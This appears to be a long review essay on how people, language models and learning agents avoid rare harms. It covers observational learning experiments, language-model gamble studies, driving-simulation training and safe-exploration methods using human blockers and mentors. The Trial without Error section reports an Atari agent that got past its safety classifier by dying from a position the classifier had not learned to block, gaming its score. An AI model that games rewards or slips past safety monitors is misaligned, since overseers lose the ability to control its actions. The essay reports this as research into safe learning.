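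The observers did about as well as the actors on most pairs, but not when choosing between the two worst letters, which won 40% and 20% of the time. People picked the better of the two 88% of the time as actors, but only 58% of the time as observers. As observers, they also overestimated how often the worst letter won. Each wrong choice in this pair lost 20 pence on average, so the observers gave up about 8 pence per choice and the actors about 2. The observers' success with the worst letter didn't improve over the nine rounds of testing, which suggests that they weren't just learning more slowly.

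In a second experiment, 16 other people acted on both days and did better on the second day, so neither the order of the sessions nor the new letters can explain the observers' mistakes. A third experiment, also with 16 people, replaced wins with losses. Participants started each session with £10 and lost money when their letter lost. The worst letter now lost 80% of the time, and observers again overrated it by underestimating how often it lost.

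Nicolle and colleagues suggest that observers are optimistic, expecting bad outcomes to happen to others more than to themselves. Observers may also blame another person's losses on that person's poor judgement. But the experiments can't show whether the error is social, because nobody watched the same outcomes without believing that another person had made the choices. It's also unclear why observers overrated only the worst letter, though it may matter that this was the only letter that never appeared beside a worse one.

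These experiments were small and involved small sums, and none of the losses were irreversible. All the probabilities were between 20% and 80%, and the option that observers overrated lost most of the time. A rare harm is more like the letter that lost 20% of the time, and observers estimated the lower loss probabilities fairly accurately. The results therefore don't show that people underrate a rare disaster when it happens to someone else.

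### How much other people's outcomes count

*The tree of experience in the forest of information* (Simonsohn, Karlsson and colleagues, 2008) tested whether people give more weight to events that affect them directly. In the first experiment, 72 Swedish students played a game in groups of four. Each player chose a number from 1 to 7. If all four chose 7, each earned 130 kronor, but if anyone chose 1, those who chose 7 earned only 10. Choosing 1 always earned 70. After each of the ten rounds, all 12 people in a session saw everyone's choices, and a computer shuffled them into new groups.

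Because the groups were random, a low number in another group was as good a warning about the next round as a low number in a player's own group, but players responded about twice as strongly to their own. In two further experiments, pairs played a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. Only the previous partner's behaviour had a statistically significant effect. Players had noticed what the others did, since they recalled it accurately in one experiment and wrote it down after every round in the other.

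Whether this bias matters for a rare harm depends on how strong it is. Suppose someone has tried the original option B, with its 1 in 1,000 chance of losing 1,000 points, 500 times without a loss, and has watched others try it 500 times with one loss. Weighting all the trials equally gives a risk of 1 in 1,000. Weighting the others' trials half as much gives 1 in 1,500, which still makes the safe option A the better choice. The person would choose B only if they weighted the others' trials less than about a nineteenth as much as their own. The first experiment's bias would therefore matter little here, but ignoring the others' outcomes, as players in the prisoner's dilemma seemed to do, would lead to the wrong choice.

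Watching somebody get hurt can have a much stronger effect. Many of Mueller and colleagues' participants took an extra step to avoid a door marked with a threatening signal they knew only from a video. On the first trip, 52% used only the safe door, 32% used only the threatening one and 16% tried both. People who found the threatening signal more uncomfortable than the safe one avoided it more. Avoiding the threatening door took extra effort and had no actual benefit, because nothing bad ever happened there.

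People's bodies also seem to react to a threat they have watched someone else face much as they do to one they have felt. Simonsohn and colleagues describe an experiment by Olsson and Phelps that measured how much people sweated at a signal for electric shocks. People who had received the shocks sweated slightly more than people who had watched someone else receive them, but the difference wasn't significant. *Resolving temporal threat uncertainty by observational learning* reports two experiments in which people learned from others whether a threat was predictable. This learning closely resembled first-hand learning. According to *Prefrontal cortex, amygdala, and threat processing*, watching someone receive shocks and being told about them both activate the amygdala, the insula and part of the cingulate cortex, as direct experience does.

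### What could reconcile these findings

The two sets of experiments partly answer different questions, because an observed harm can change behaviour and still count for less than a harm of one's own. Mueller and colleagues showed that watching can make people avoid something, but they had no comparison group of participants who had felt the harm themselves. Such participants might have accepted a longer detour.

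The tasks also differed in difficulty. To avoid the threatening door, people only had to remember which of two signals had come before something unpleasant. Nicolle and colleagues' observers did about as well as the actors at a similar task, distinguishing the best letter from the worst. They had trouble only in telling which of two bad options was worse. Observers may therefore learn which option is dangerous without learning exactly how dangerous it is, although this conclusion combines experiments with very different outcomes.

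Seeing somebody in pain is also unpleasant in itself, while seeing a red box on a screen that marks another person's loss probably isn't. In *Physiological synchrony predicts observational threat learning in humans*, two volunteers took turns receiving shocks and watching. Observers tended to learn the threat better when their bodily responses more closely matched those of the person being shocked. An observer who hardly reacts to another person's loss may therefore learn less from it.

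Observers' beliefs about the other person also matter. Selbing and Olsson (2017), in *Beliefs about Others' Abilities Alter Learning from Observation*, had 43 people watch demonstrators choose between two pictures, one followed by a shock 20% of the time and the other 80%. After each of the demonstrator's choices, the participants chose between the same two pictures and could receive a real shock. Half of the participants had read that the demonstrators were good at the task, and the other half that they were bad. Each group watched two demonstrators, one who learned the task and one who chose at random.

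The demonstrators' real ability made no detectable difference, as one would expect when observers can see the outcomes. But observers who had read that the demonstrators were bad at the task made worse choices themselves. They were also less accurate when they estimated how many shocks the demonstrators had received, and their pupils widened less just before the demonstrators chose. Selbing and Olsson conclude that these observers were paying less attention.

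This could be a serious problem with accidents, because people who have them often look incompetent. If the office robots' operators believe that only careless colleagues let a robot fall down the stairs, they may pay little attention to how those falls happened, and so learn least from the trips that are most informative about the danger.

To measure the difference properly, researchers would have to expose people to matched harms, some experienced and some observed, and then offer them detours of several lengths, but none of these experiments did both.

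### A loss of 32 points, read about or sampled

Reading the odds can lead to different choices than either kind of experience does. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, Hertwig, Barron and colleagues offered students a choice between a certain loss of 3 points and a 10% chance of losing 32 points, an average loss of 3.2. Each point was worth 2 cents.

Twenty-five students read this description, and 64% took the certain loss. Another 25 saw only two buttons. They could press each one as often as they liked to see its possible outcomes, without winning or losing anything. They then made a single choice for real money, and only 28% took the certain loss.

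Someone who takes the certain loss gives up 3 points to remove a 10% risk of the large loss, so they weigh the large loss at 30 points or more (3 / 0.1). Of the readers, 64% weighed it that heavily, compared with 28% of the samplers. Neither choice was a serious mistake, since the two options differed by only 0.2 points on average.

This is the description-experience gap, and it also appeared with rare gains. When the unlikely outcome was a prize of 32 points, more readers than samplers took the gamble. Across the six problems, the two groups differed by an average of 36 percentage points, although the difference in one problem wasn't statistically significant.

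Hertwig and colleagues think the gap could explain some disagreements between doctors and parents about vaccination. Parents who looked up the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough at the time would have read that about 1 child in 14,000 had a seizure afterwards. A doctor may know the same figure but also has experience to draw on, and one who has vaccinated 1,000 children has about a 93% chance of never having seen such a seizure.

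### Sampling error and underweighting

Two explanations are possible for why people who learn by sampling give a rare loss so little influence. One is sampling error, in which the loss is missing from their sample or underrepresented in it. This would mislead even someone who used the sample perfectly. The other is underweighting in the strict sense, in which the sample accurately represents how often the loss occurs, but people may still let it affect their choices too little.

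Sampling error was common among Hertwig and colleagues' students. They typically pressed each button only about seven times, and across all the problems, 78% of them saw the rare outcome less often than its probability implied. When the rare outcome was bad, they chose the risky option 92% of the time if they had seen it less often than expected, and 50% of the time if they had seen it at least as often as expected. Fox and Hadar argued that sampling error accounts for the gap, as Barron and Ursino (2013) explain in *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions*. Barron and Ursino themselves argue that sampling error does not fully explain underweighting.

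A rough calculation also suggests that sampling error isn't the whole explanation. If every student had pressed the risky button seven times, 48% would never have seen the loss of 32 and should have chosen that button, because it would have seemed to lose them nothing. The other 52% would have seen at least one such loss, averaging 4.6 points or more per press, and should have preferred to lose 3. But only 28% of all the students chose to lose 3. This is weak evidence, because 28% of the 25 students is only seven people, and some students probably pressed more or fewer than seven times.

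Better evidence comes from experiments in which people are almost certain to see the loss. Horowitz and Plonsky (2025), in *LLM Agents Display Human Biases but Exhibit Distinct Learning Patterns*, asked people to choose 100 times between nothing and a gamble that paid 1 point 90% of the time and lost 10 points otherwise. After each choice, participants saw what both options had produced, so even someone who never gambled would have seen about ten losses. The gamble lost 0.1 points on average, but people chose it 71% of the time. They chose it less as the experiment went on but still favoured it in the last 20 rounds.

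Sampling error and underweighting need different remedies. A record of other people's outcomes can supply a loss that is missing from a learner's own sample. If the learner has already seen the loss but gives it too little weight, more outcomes of the same kind may not help much, and stating the probability may work better. Sampling error matters more for the rarest harms. Someone who tries an option seven times has a 0.7% chance of experiencing a 1 in 1,000 loss, so the sample usually contains no such loss to underweight.

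### Looking over a partner's shoulder

A person who watches someone else sample has the same evidence as the sampler but isn't directly involved. Gutoreva and Ludvig (2024), in *Risky Decisions from Personal and Observed Experience*, therefore expected watching to be more like reading a description, with observers underweighting rare outcomes less than samplers do. They seated pairs of participants at one computer. One participant opened two virtual doors a total of 40 times while the other watched, and then each privately chose a door for a possible cash bonus. Both participants took each role during the experiment.

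In the first experiment, 80 people made the choice consistent with underweighting the rare outcome 59.7% of the time after sampling for themselves and 54.0% of the time after watching. In the second, which used only rare prizes, 98 people took the gamble 36.7% of the time after sampling and 40.3% after watching. Both differences were in the expected direction, but neither was statistically significant. When the rare outcome was a disappointment, such as a 5% chance of getting nothing from a door that usually paid £2, people chose almost identically in both roles.

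These results don't settle whether people treat a disaster they watched like one of their own. Gutoreva and Ludvig point out that neither experiment included losses, and they propose testing rare disasters next. Sampling was also free, so nobody saw a partner lose money. About a third of the participants noticed that they were facing the same problems twice. Still, watching made little difference in these experiments, which suggests that the observers' optimism in Nicolle and colleagues' study may not extend to every task.

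### When other people's choices reduce excessive caution

Other people can weaken the hot stove effect, the excessive caution that follows early bad luck, even when no one can see what anyone else earned.

Toyokawa and Gaissmaier (2022), in *Conformist social learning leads to self-organised prevention against adverse bias*, studied this with simulations and an online experiment. In their model, the probability that a person chooses the risky option is

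P = (1 − σ)A + σS

Here A is the probability based on the person's own results, S reflects how many others are choosing the option, and σ is the weight given to the others. With two options,

S = Nᵣᶿ / (Nᵣᶿ + Nₛᶿ)

where Nᵣ and Nₛ are the numbers of people choosing the risky and the safe option. If θ is 1, S is simply the share of people who choose the risky option. With a higher θ, the majority has more influence than its size alone would give it.

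Option C pays 3 points half of the time and nothing otherwise. Someone who got nothing on both of their first tries might then choose it only 5% of the time. If 30% of the group is choosing C, σ is 0.2 and θ is 1, that probability rises to 10%. Most of the group still prefers the safe option, but the unlucky person now tries C twice as often and has more chances to find out that it's good. As more people discover this, C can become the majority's choice, and conformity then speeds up the change. Mild conformity can therefore correct excessive caution. If θ is 4 instead, the minority has hardly any influence and the person's probability of choosing C falls slightly, from 5% to 4.7%, so strong conformity can preserve that caution.

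The experiment had 585 participants, of whom 185 chose alone and 400 in groups of two to eight. Group members could see how many others had chosen each option but not what they had earned. In the fitted model, the average weight on others' choices was about a tenth. In three tasks where a risky option paid more on average than the safe one, people who gave more weight to others' choices took more risks, as the model predicted. But most groups did not switch completely from the safe option to the risky one, which Toyokawa and Gaissmaier attribute partly to the small weight people gave each other's choices.

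In a fourth task, the risky option paid less on average, and people who gave more weight to others' choices took more risks there too. Toyokawa and Gaissmaier expect this effect to matter little in everyday life, where riskier options often pay more. The effect could matter a lot with the original option B. After 500 tries each, about 61% of people have never had the loss and still choose B. With σ at 0.1 and θ at 1, someone who has lost 1,000 points and would otherwise never choose B again would choose it about 6% of the time, only because the others are choosing it.

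### Escaping a false belief about danger

Other people's choices can also help someone who has wrongly learned that a whole category is dangerous. Hayes, Young and colleagues, in *Overcoming Learning Traps Through Social Learning*, asked 324 people to play beekeepers. Harvesting from friendly bees earned 1 point and harvesting from dangerous ones lost 3. Bees were dangerous only if they had a particular combination of two features, such as spots and double wings. Players who skipped a hive didn't find out what would have happened.

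Many players learned an oversimplified rule, such as avoiding all spotted bees. This rule kept them from being stung, but they avoided half of the bees when only a quarter were dangerous. They earned an average of 0.5 points per hive, while the correct rule would have earned them 0.75. Players rarely give up such a rule on their own. Hayes and colleagues note that fewer than 5% did so in an earlier experiment, even with many more chances to learn.

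After 64 hives, the players watched a virtual player decide whether to harvest from another 32, without seeing the results. In the first experiment, almost 40% of the trapped players who watched the virtual player use the correct rule were using it by the end. Of those who watched it make the same mistake they were making, 93% continued to make it. In the second experiment, the virtual player had a different false belief from the trapped players. For example, it avoided all double-winged bees while they avoided all spotted ones. About 30% of the trapped players still found the correct rule.

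Seeing somebody harvest from bees they had been avoiding seems to have led these players to try those bees. They probably weren't just imitating, since copying the second kind of demonstrator would have replaced one mistake with another. Players who already knew the correct rule weren't swayed by a demonstrator who avoided too much, but those who hadn't settled on a clear rule often adopted whatever they saw. In the first experiment, 48% of those who watched someone use an oversimplified rule ended up using it. An experiment by Budiono and colleagues, which Hayes and colleagues summarise, found smaller benefits when players saw the other person's decisions one at a time alongside their own.

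All of the virtual players avoided the bees that were actually dangerous. The experiments therefore don't show whether watching a reckless person would make someone give up justified caution. Participants could also lose at most 3 points by trying an avoided hive. If a sting could be fatal, a person would need to know that the demonstrator had good reasons for approaching, but an observer who sees only choices can't distinguish a knowledgeable beekeeper from one who hasn't been stung yet.

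### Language models choosing from descriptions and histories

Researchers have tested language models on similar choices by putting the odds or the past outcomes into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. Reading these outcomes doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and a new conversation doesn't include the losses unless somebody adds them again. The model also doesn't bear the losses. A history in a prompt is therefore closer to a written record than to the experience that changes a robot's policy in reinforcement learning.

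In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 language models and 360 people choices based on three pairs of gambles. The prompt either stated the odds, such as a 70% chance of $100, or listed 20 or 100 past outcomes. Ge and colleagues call any difference in choices between these two formats the description-history gap. They compared each model's choices with the human participants' choices and with those of an imaginary chooser that always takes the option with the higher average payoff.

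The models fell into two groups. Reasoning models, which developers train to work through problems before answering, chose much as the imaginary chooser did. Among the leading models tested, the choices of GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had correlations of between 0.86 and 1 with that chooser's, and they changed only moderately when the models read histories instead of odds. The choices of conversational models such as GPT-4.1 had correlations below 0.5 and changed greatly. They also depended on the order of the options and on whether the prompt described the outcomes as gains or losses. Comparisons between paired openly available models, one with training in mathematical reasoning and one without, suggest that this training is an important cause of the difference.

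The open reasoning models also had large gaps. Larger open models chose more like the imaginary chooser than smaller ones did, but their choices changed more between the two formats. The length of the histories probably wasn't the problem, because they took up only a small part of the text the models could read at once, and many models did better with 100 outcomes than with 20.

The gap in models may not have the same cause as the gap in people. Reading histories moved people's choices closer to those of the imaginary chooser, but moved the models' choices further away. When Ge and colleagues fitted a standard model of risky choice to the data, most leading conversational models seemed to overweight small probabilities after reading a history, whereas people who sample usually underweight them. The researchers warn that these estimates are unreliable, and because the study used only three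 pairs of gambles, its results may not apply to very rare losses.

Even a model that reasons perfectly can't find a loss that isn't in the history. If a prompt lists 100 outcomes of the original B, there is about a 90% chance that all of them are gains of 1.1 points. In that case, a model that always picks the option with the higher average would choose B over A, but it would choose A if the prompt stated the odds.

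### Language models that learn from feedback

Horowitz and Plonsky gave language models the same 100-round tasks as their human participants. The models, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, were small and are now far behind the best. In each round, the models chose an option and then read what both options had produced. In one version, earlier rounds remained in the conversation. In the other, each new prompt also listed every earlier choice and outcome.

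In the task with the rare loss of 10 points, the models chose the losing gamble 74% to 90% of the time, depending on the model and the version, compared with 71% for people. The models' choices from one round to the next differed from people's, even though these overall rates look like a slightly stronger form of the human tendency. Across four tasks, the models picked whichever option had paid more in the previous round 78% to 91% of the time, compared with 67% for people.

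After a loss of 10, the models nearly always avoided the gamble in the next round, but a round later they chose it about as often as before. People reacted less strongly at first, but their reaction lasted longer. They chose the gamble again 67% of the time immediately after losing 10 points on it, compared with 78% after a win. They were most willing to gamble three rounds after a loss, then became warier for roughly the next ten rounds. Horowitz and Plonsky think people were looking for patterns in random outcomes.

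A chooser that follows only the previous round responds to how often an option loses, but not to how much it loses. In this task, it would take the gamble 90% of the time, because the gamble pays more than nothing in 90% of rounds. It would choose the original B over A 99.9% of the time, whether B's rare loss was 1,000 points or a million. Listing the full history in every prompt somewhat reduced the models' tendency to follow the previous round but didn't remove it, even though they could have worked out the averages from the list.

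The leading reasoning models in Ge and colleagues' study used the outcomes they read much better than Horowitz and Plonsky's models did. But they made one choice after reading a complete history, while Horowitz and Plonsky's models made a hundred choices in a row, so the improvement could come from the newer models, the easier task or both. Neither study shows what a model would learn if its developers used the same outcomes as rewards in training. A loss would then change the model's weights and could affect its choices long after the loss was gone from the prompt.

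## Practising online without suffering the harm: simulation and human help

An agent that learns from its own losses normally has to incur them first. Engineers can avoid this by letting the losses happen in a simulator, or by having a person step in before a real one happens. Either way, the agent still encounters the situations that its own behaviour leads to, which it can't do when it learns from a fixed record. But the simulator's builders or the person who steps in must know about the danger beforehand.

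### Adding crashes to recordings of careful driving

Careful drivers hardly ever crash, so recordings of their driving contain little information about what leads to a crash. *ChauffeurNet* (Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale, 2018) used recordings from the self-driving car company Waymo that covered about 60 days of continuous driving and contained no real collisions. A network trained only to imitate these recordings sometimes got stuck behind a parked car on a narrow street, or hit it.

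Their network receives an overhead map of the scene, made by a separate system, rather than camera images. Other road users appear on the map as boxes, and the network predicts where the car should go over the next two seconds. This format makes recordings easy to alter. The researchers took a stretch of driving, moved the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre in each direction and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They then fitted a smooth path from the original start, through the altered point, to the original end. The altered paths show how to recover from an error, which careful demonstrators seldom show. The researchers also kept the altered paths that run into other cars or off the road.

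Since copying a crash would teach the network to crash, they gave altered examples a tenth of the weight of real ones and added separate penalties for bad outcomes. The one for collisions is

penalty = (1/WH) Σ B(x, y) · Obj(x, y)

where B is the predicted probability that the car will cover a given square of a W by H grid, and Obj is 1 if another road user occupies that square and 0 otherwise. With real recordings alone, this penalty soon stops mattering, because the network learns to stay close to drivers who never hit anything. The artificial crashes keep it active. In the final version, training also ignored the imitation objective for a random half of the examples.

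The penalty measures overlapping area, which is a poor guide to harm. The squares are 20 centimetres wide, so a pedestrian occupying 60 by 60 centimetres covers 9 of them, while a car of 4.5 by 2 metres covers 225. Driving fully over the pedestrian therefore incurs one twenty-fifth of the penalty for overlapping the car completely. The network may still avoid pedestrians because the drivers it imitates do, but the penalty does not train it to give them priority over cars.

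In 20 simulated approaches to a parked car, the final network hit the car in 10%, while every earlier version hit it about half the time. Some approaches were too fast for any driver to avoid a collision. The final network always recovered from starting off-centre on a curve, which the network trained only by imitation never did. But when it came up very fast behind a slow car, it tried to squeeze past and grazed the edge of the road in two of 20 runs. A version that gave imitation less weight did better there, though two runs are too few to conclude much.

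Bansal and colleagues also had the final network drive a real car, and it handled turns and stop signs. They still considered the network less capable than conventional planning software, and found it sometimes too aggressive in rare situations. They expected that learning to handle such situations would require the network to explore in simulation.

### Reinforcement learning in simulated traffic

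Programmers choose which mistakes to add to a recording, but in reinforcement learning the car makes its own. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, combined the two approaches at Waymo by maximising

E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ] + λ · E[ log π(a|s) ]

The first term is the policy's expected reward when it drives in a simulator. The second is behavioural cloning on recordings of human drivers, and λ sets its weight. Both terms guide the car in common situations, but only the reward guides it in situations the drivers never got into.

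The reward is zero as long as the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and from the edge of the road. The car loses 1 point per time step while touching another vehicle and 2 points per time step while a metre or more off the road. The penalty per step is therefore the same for a collision at 50 kilometres per hour as for one at 5. The discount factor is 0.92, so the penalty for a collision 50 steps ahead has about 1.5% of the weight of an immediate one. Lu and colleagues adjusted such settings to make training work, so they are not estimates of how bad a crash is.

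The data came from over 100,000 miles of driving in San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. To find the hardest segments, the researchers trained a classifier to predict whether one of Waymo's existing planners would have a collision or a near miss. They then trained four kinds of policy on the hardest 10% and tested them on new segments, counting any collision or departure from the road as a failure. One of the four, MGAIL, is an imitation method in which the policy drives in the simulator and is trained to reach the same situations as the human drivers.

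| Method | Failures, hardest 1% | Failures, hardest 10% | Failures, all segments | Distance compared with human driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural cloning | 5.79% | 3.45% | 3.64% | 98% |
| MGAIL | 4.21% | 2.57% | 2.45% | 97% |
| Reinforcement learning only | 4.33% | 4.11% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Cloning plus reinforcement learning | 2.59% | 2.01% | 2.81% | 88% |

On the hardest segments, the combined method failed 38% less often than MGAIL and 55% less often than cloning, but it had no advantage over MGAIL on the full range of driving. It also covered less distance than either imitation method, so some of its safety may have come from driving more cautiously. When Lu and colleagues added a small reward for progress, the car went considerably further without failing much more often, but a large reward made it less safe.

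These results are from 2022 and compare ways of training, so they don't show how often current driverless cars crash. Simulators are still a standard place to study dangerous mistakes. The 2026 experiments with running robots that lose their legs and with objects that fall off tables both used them.

### What a simulator leaves out

In Lu and colleagues' simulator, other road users replayed their recorded movements whatever the car did. The researchers examined 40 of the combined method's failures, and in 15 of them another vehicle had run into the car because the car had moved differently than in the recording. A real driver would probably have braked in many of those cases. The simulator can also miss crashes. A simulated car can cut into a gap without consequences, whereas a real driver might swerve to avoid it and hit someone else.

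A simulator also contains only the hazards that its builders or its recordings put there. If engineers build one from a floor plan that omits the open staircase, the office robot can practise a million trips across simulated solid floor. It will then learn to treat the shortest route as safe, even if that route crosses the staircase in the real building.

Even when a simulator includes a hazard, the hazard may occur at the wrong rate. Suppose the designers make the short route end in a fall on 1 trip in 10 to give the robot plenty of practice, although the real risk is 1 in 10,000. With a penalty of 1,000 points per fall, the expected loss on that route is 100 points per trip instead of 0.1. A robot that learns these odds will accept a detour of almost three hours to avoid a risk that justifies a detour of only ten seconds. The designers could correct this by dividing the penalty by 1,000,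 but only if they know the real risk.

### A person who blocks dangerous actions

In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) had a person supervise agents learning Atari games. The person watched the game and saw each action the agent proposed. If the action would be catastrophic, the person substituted a safe one, and the agent received a penalty. After about four and a half hours, an image classifier trained on the person's decisions took over permanently. Missing a catastrophe is worse than a false alarm, so the researchers made the classifier block as readily as they could while still letting the agent learn the game.

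An agent's death in an Atari game harms no one, so the researchers chose certain outcomes to count as catastrophes. In Pong, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen; in Space Invaders, shooting one's own defensive barriers; and in Road Runner, losing a life on the first level. Unsupervised agents caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. Supervised agents caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play both well. In Road Runner, supervision reduced deaths from one every 200 frames to one every 10,000.

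The Road Runner agents kept dying partly because dying can raise their score. An agent that loses a life at the right moment repeats part of the first level, where it earns more points than on the second. An early version of the classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent had learned to do it by waiting in the top right corner until the Coyote caught it. This position looked unlike most others, and the classifier did not block it. The researchers then spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the 20,000 labelled frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

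For comparison, some agents received the penalty without being blocked. In Pong and Road Runner the penalty was larger than the best score an agent could earn, so causing a catastrophe was never worthwhile. The unblocked agents still caused occasional catastrophes in all three games. To find out why, Saunders and colleagues measured how often the blocked Pong agent still tried to enter the forbidden zone after it had mastered the game.

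It did so in 1.2% of episodes while it was learning. When the researchers stopped the learning, the rate fell to 0.3%, and when the agent also always took its most probable action, it fell to zero. Removing the randomness while learning continued gave a higher rate, 7.9%. The main cause therefore seems to be the forgetting that Lipton and colleagues described. During training, the probability that the agent's network assigned to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. An agent like this depends on its blocker for safety, and removing the blocker could lead to an accident even after years without one.

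The blocker also takes a lot of work to train. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

human time = time per frame × frames per attempted catastrophe × catastrophes needed

In Pong, the person spent 0.8 seconds on each frame, the agent attempted a catastrophe every 166 frames, and the classifier needed 120 examples, so the person's work took about four and a half hours. An agent that had already learned to avoid the zone would attempt a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would take 110 days. In Montezuma's Revenge, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the ledges it could fall from, and a person would have to watch it for at least a year.

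This kind of supervision takes more human effort when the harm is rarer, and more still when the learner is more careful. One remedy is to have the agent look for catastrophes early on, while a person is there to block them. Another is to call the person only when the agent reaches an unfamiliar situation.

The person must also be able to recognise the danger in time. Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that a player could avoid at the last moment. Losing a point in Pong would not have been suitable, because the decisive mistake often comes hundreds of frames earlier. Cohen and colleagues add that a person may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions just because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger when an agent begins it. In such cases, the person's own actions are a better guide to safety than their vetoes would be.

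### Mentors who need not be experts

Some theorists therefore let the agent hand over a decision to a mentor and observe the result. Kosoy (2017), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning with a Merely Sane Advisor*, requires that the mentor never take an action whose harm remains significant however far ahead the agent looks. This rules out an action that leads to a fatal fall but allows one that causes a minute's delay, because the delay becomes negligible over a long enough future. The mentor must also have at least a small fixed probability of taking a nearly optimal action in every situation. A mentor who chose at random among safe routes would qualify, as long as the best route was one of them.

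Kosoy's agent starts with a list of possible worlds, one of which is the real one, and knows how the mentor would behave in each. It picks a world according to its current beliefs and works out what would be best there. It takes an action by itself only if, in every world it still considers possible, the mentor might take that action. Otherwise, it lets the mentor decide and uses the mentor's choice to rule out some worlds. For example, if a robot isn't sure whether there is a staircase behind a door, it won't go through the door until it has seen enough of its mentor's behaviour to rule out a dangerous drop.

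Kosoy proves that, without any resets, the agent's average shortfall from the best possible policy is at most proportional to (1 − γ)^(1/4), where γ is the discount factor. The shortfall goes to zero as γ approaches 1, so the agent can eventually do much better than its mentor. The proof covers worlds with a finite number of states. The mentor must already be able to avoid every catastrophe, which Kosoy acknowledges is unrealistic for humans.

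Cohen and colleagues proposed an agent called Mentee as an alternative to the agents that, by their theorem, end up destroyed or incapacitated. Mentee holds beliefs about the world and about how its mentor behaves. It defers to the mentor more often when it expects to learn more from watching, and otherwise takes the action it expects to bring the most reward. Because it starts with limited uncertainty, it can learn only a limited amount, so the probability that it defers goes to zero. In the long run it gets at least as much reward as the mentor would from the same point. These results hold in every computable world, provided Mentee considered the mentor's actual policy possible from the start.

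In the experiment, Mentee moved around a 10 by 10 grid where each square had a 20% chance of hiding a trap. An agent that entered a trap lost 30 points on every step from then on. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee deferred to the mentor on about 6.7% of steps and earned more than the mentor did. It also earned more than the three agents that explored for themselves, which kept exploring until they fell into traps.

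Mentee explores safely if its mentor is safe, but Cohen and colleagues don't guarantee that it is safe when it isn't exploring. Suppose its mentor always chooses the safe option A over the fatal option B. Mentee soon learns to predict the mentor's actions and their results, so it stops deferring, but it has no evidence about B. If its initial beliefs favour B, it will choose B. Kosoy's agent would not, because it never takes an action that its mentor certainly wouldn't take.

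### Asking for help to avoid a catastrophe

In 2024, Plaut and colleagues modelled an agent whose only goal is to avoid catastrophe. In each round, the agent observes its situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who then chooses the action. An action's payoff is the probability that it avoids catastrophe in that round, given that none has happened yet. Multiplying the payoffs therefore gives the agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole run. Regret is the mentor's chance of doing so minus the agent's, and the aim is to bring regret close to zero.

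The agent never observes a payoff, since nobody can see the probability of an accident that didn't happen. It learns only from the mentor's answers, so it must be able to apply an answer to other situations. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

| μ(x, π(x)) − μ(x, π(x′)) | ≤ L · ‖x − x′‖

Here μ is the payoff, π(x) is the mentor's action in situation x, and L is a constant. If the agent is in situation x but takes the mentor's action from a different situation x′, the added risk is at most L times the distance between x and x′.

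This assumption isn't enough. Suppose each situation is a number between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe, chosen by a separate coin toss. The other action carries a risk of catastrophe that rises from zero at the section's borders to 1 in 20,000 in the middle. An agent makes a million decisions and asks the mentor about 1,000 of them. It has no information about at least 9,000 sections, so it chooses wrongly about 450,000 times, at an average risk of 1 in 40,000. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about 1 in 77,000, while the mentor is certain to avoid it. Plaut and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, catastrophe is almost certain for any agent whose questions become a vanishing share of its decisions.

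To avoid this result, the mentor's policy must belong to a known family that is simple enough to learn. One such family is "take the detour if the clearance beside the stairs is below d", where only d is unknown. An answer about one clearance narrows down the answers for other clearances. For this family, the main theorem also requires the situations to arrive with some randomness, so that nobody can arrange them in the worst possible order.

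Under these conditions, Plaut and colleagues give an algorithm whose regret and rate of asking for help both go to zero as the planned number of decisions, T, grows. If n numbers describe a situation, the regret falls roughly in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+1)) and the rate of asking to T^(−1/(4n+2)). The total risk can be smaller in a longer run because the agent is stricter about which situations it counts as familiar when it plans to make more decisions.

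### One decision by the office robot

Suppose the robot will make 1,000 trips, and only the clearance beside the top step varies between them. On each trip, it can pass the stairs or take the detour. Today the clearance is 1.304 metres.

The robot first decides at random whether to ask the operator regardless of the situation. With the theorem's settings, it asks in this way about 32% of the time. When it asks, it follows the operator's answer and gives less weight to every candidate rule that would have chosen differently.

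If the robot doesn't ask, it draws one of the candidate rules, with better-performing rules more likely to be drawn. Today it draws the rule of taking the detour when the clearance is below 1.25 metres, so it proposes passing. Before it acts, it searches its saved answers for the nearest clearance at which the operator chose to pass. If that is 1.310 metres, it differs from today's clearance by 6 millimetres, which is within the one-centimetre limit for a run of this length, so the robot passes. If the nearest such answer were at 1.33 metres, the robot would ask, do what the operator chose and save the answer.

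Suppose L is 0.01 per metre, so borrowing an answer from a metre away adds at most one percentage point of risk. Passing at 1.304 metres then adds at most 0.00006 to the risk of the operator's own choice, even if the operator would have taken the detour. At the one-centimetre limit, a mistake adds at most 0.0001. If the robot makes 50 mistakes in the whole run, its chance of getting through is at most half a percentage point below the operator's. For a run of a million trips, the limit would be a tenth of a millimetre.

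The robot can do all this without falling or knowing L, but it never learns how bad a fall is. The same algorithm works for every danger that satisfies the assumption, and the robot ends up giving each danger about as much weight as the operator does.

### When a mistake affects the rest of the run

An agent that only has to avoid catastrophe could meet that goal by staying in the loading bay if its mentor did. In 2025, Plaut and colleagues extended the result to agents that also have to earn rewards, in settings where an action can permanently close off better states and nobody resets the agent. In this version, regret is the total reward the mentor would have earned from the same starting point, minus the total the agent earns.

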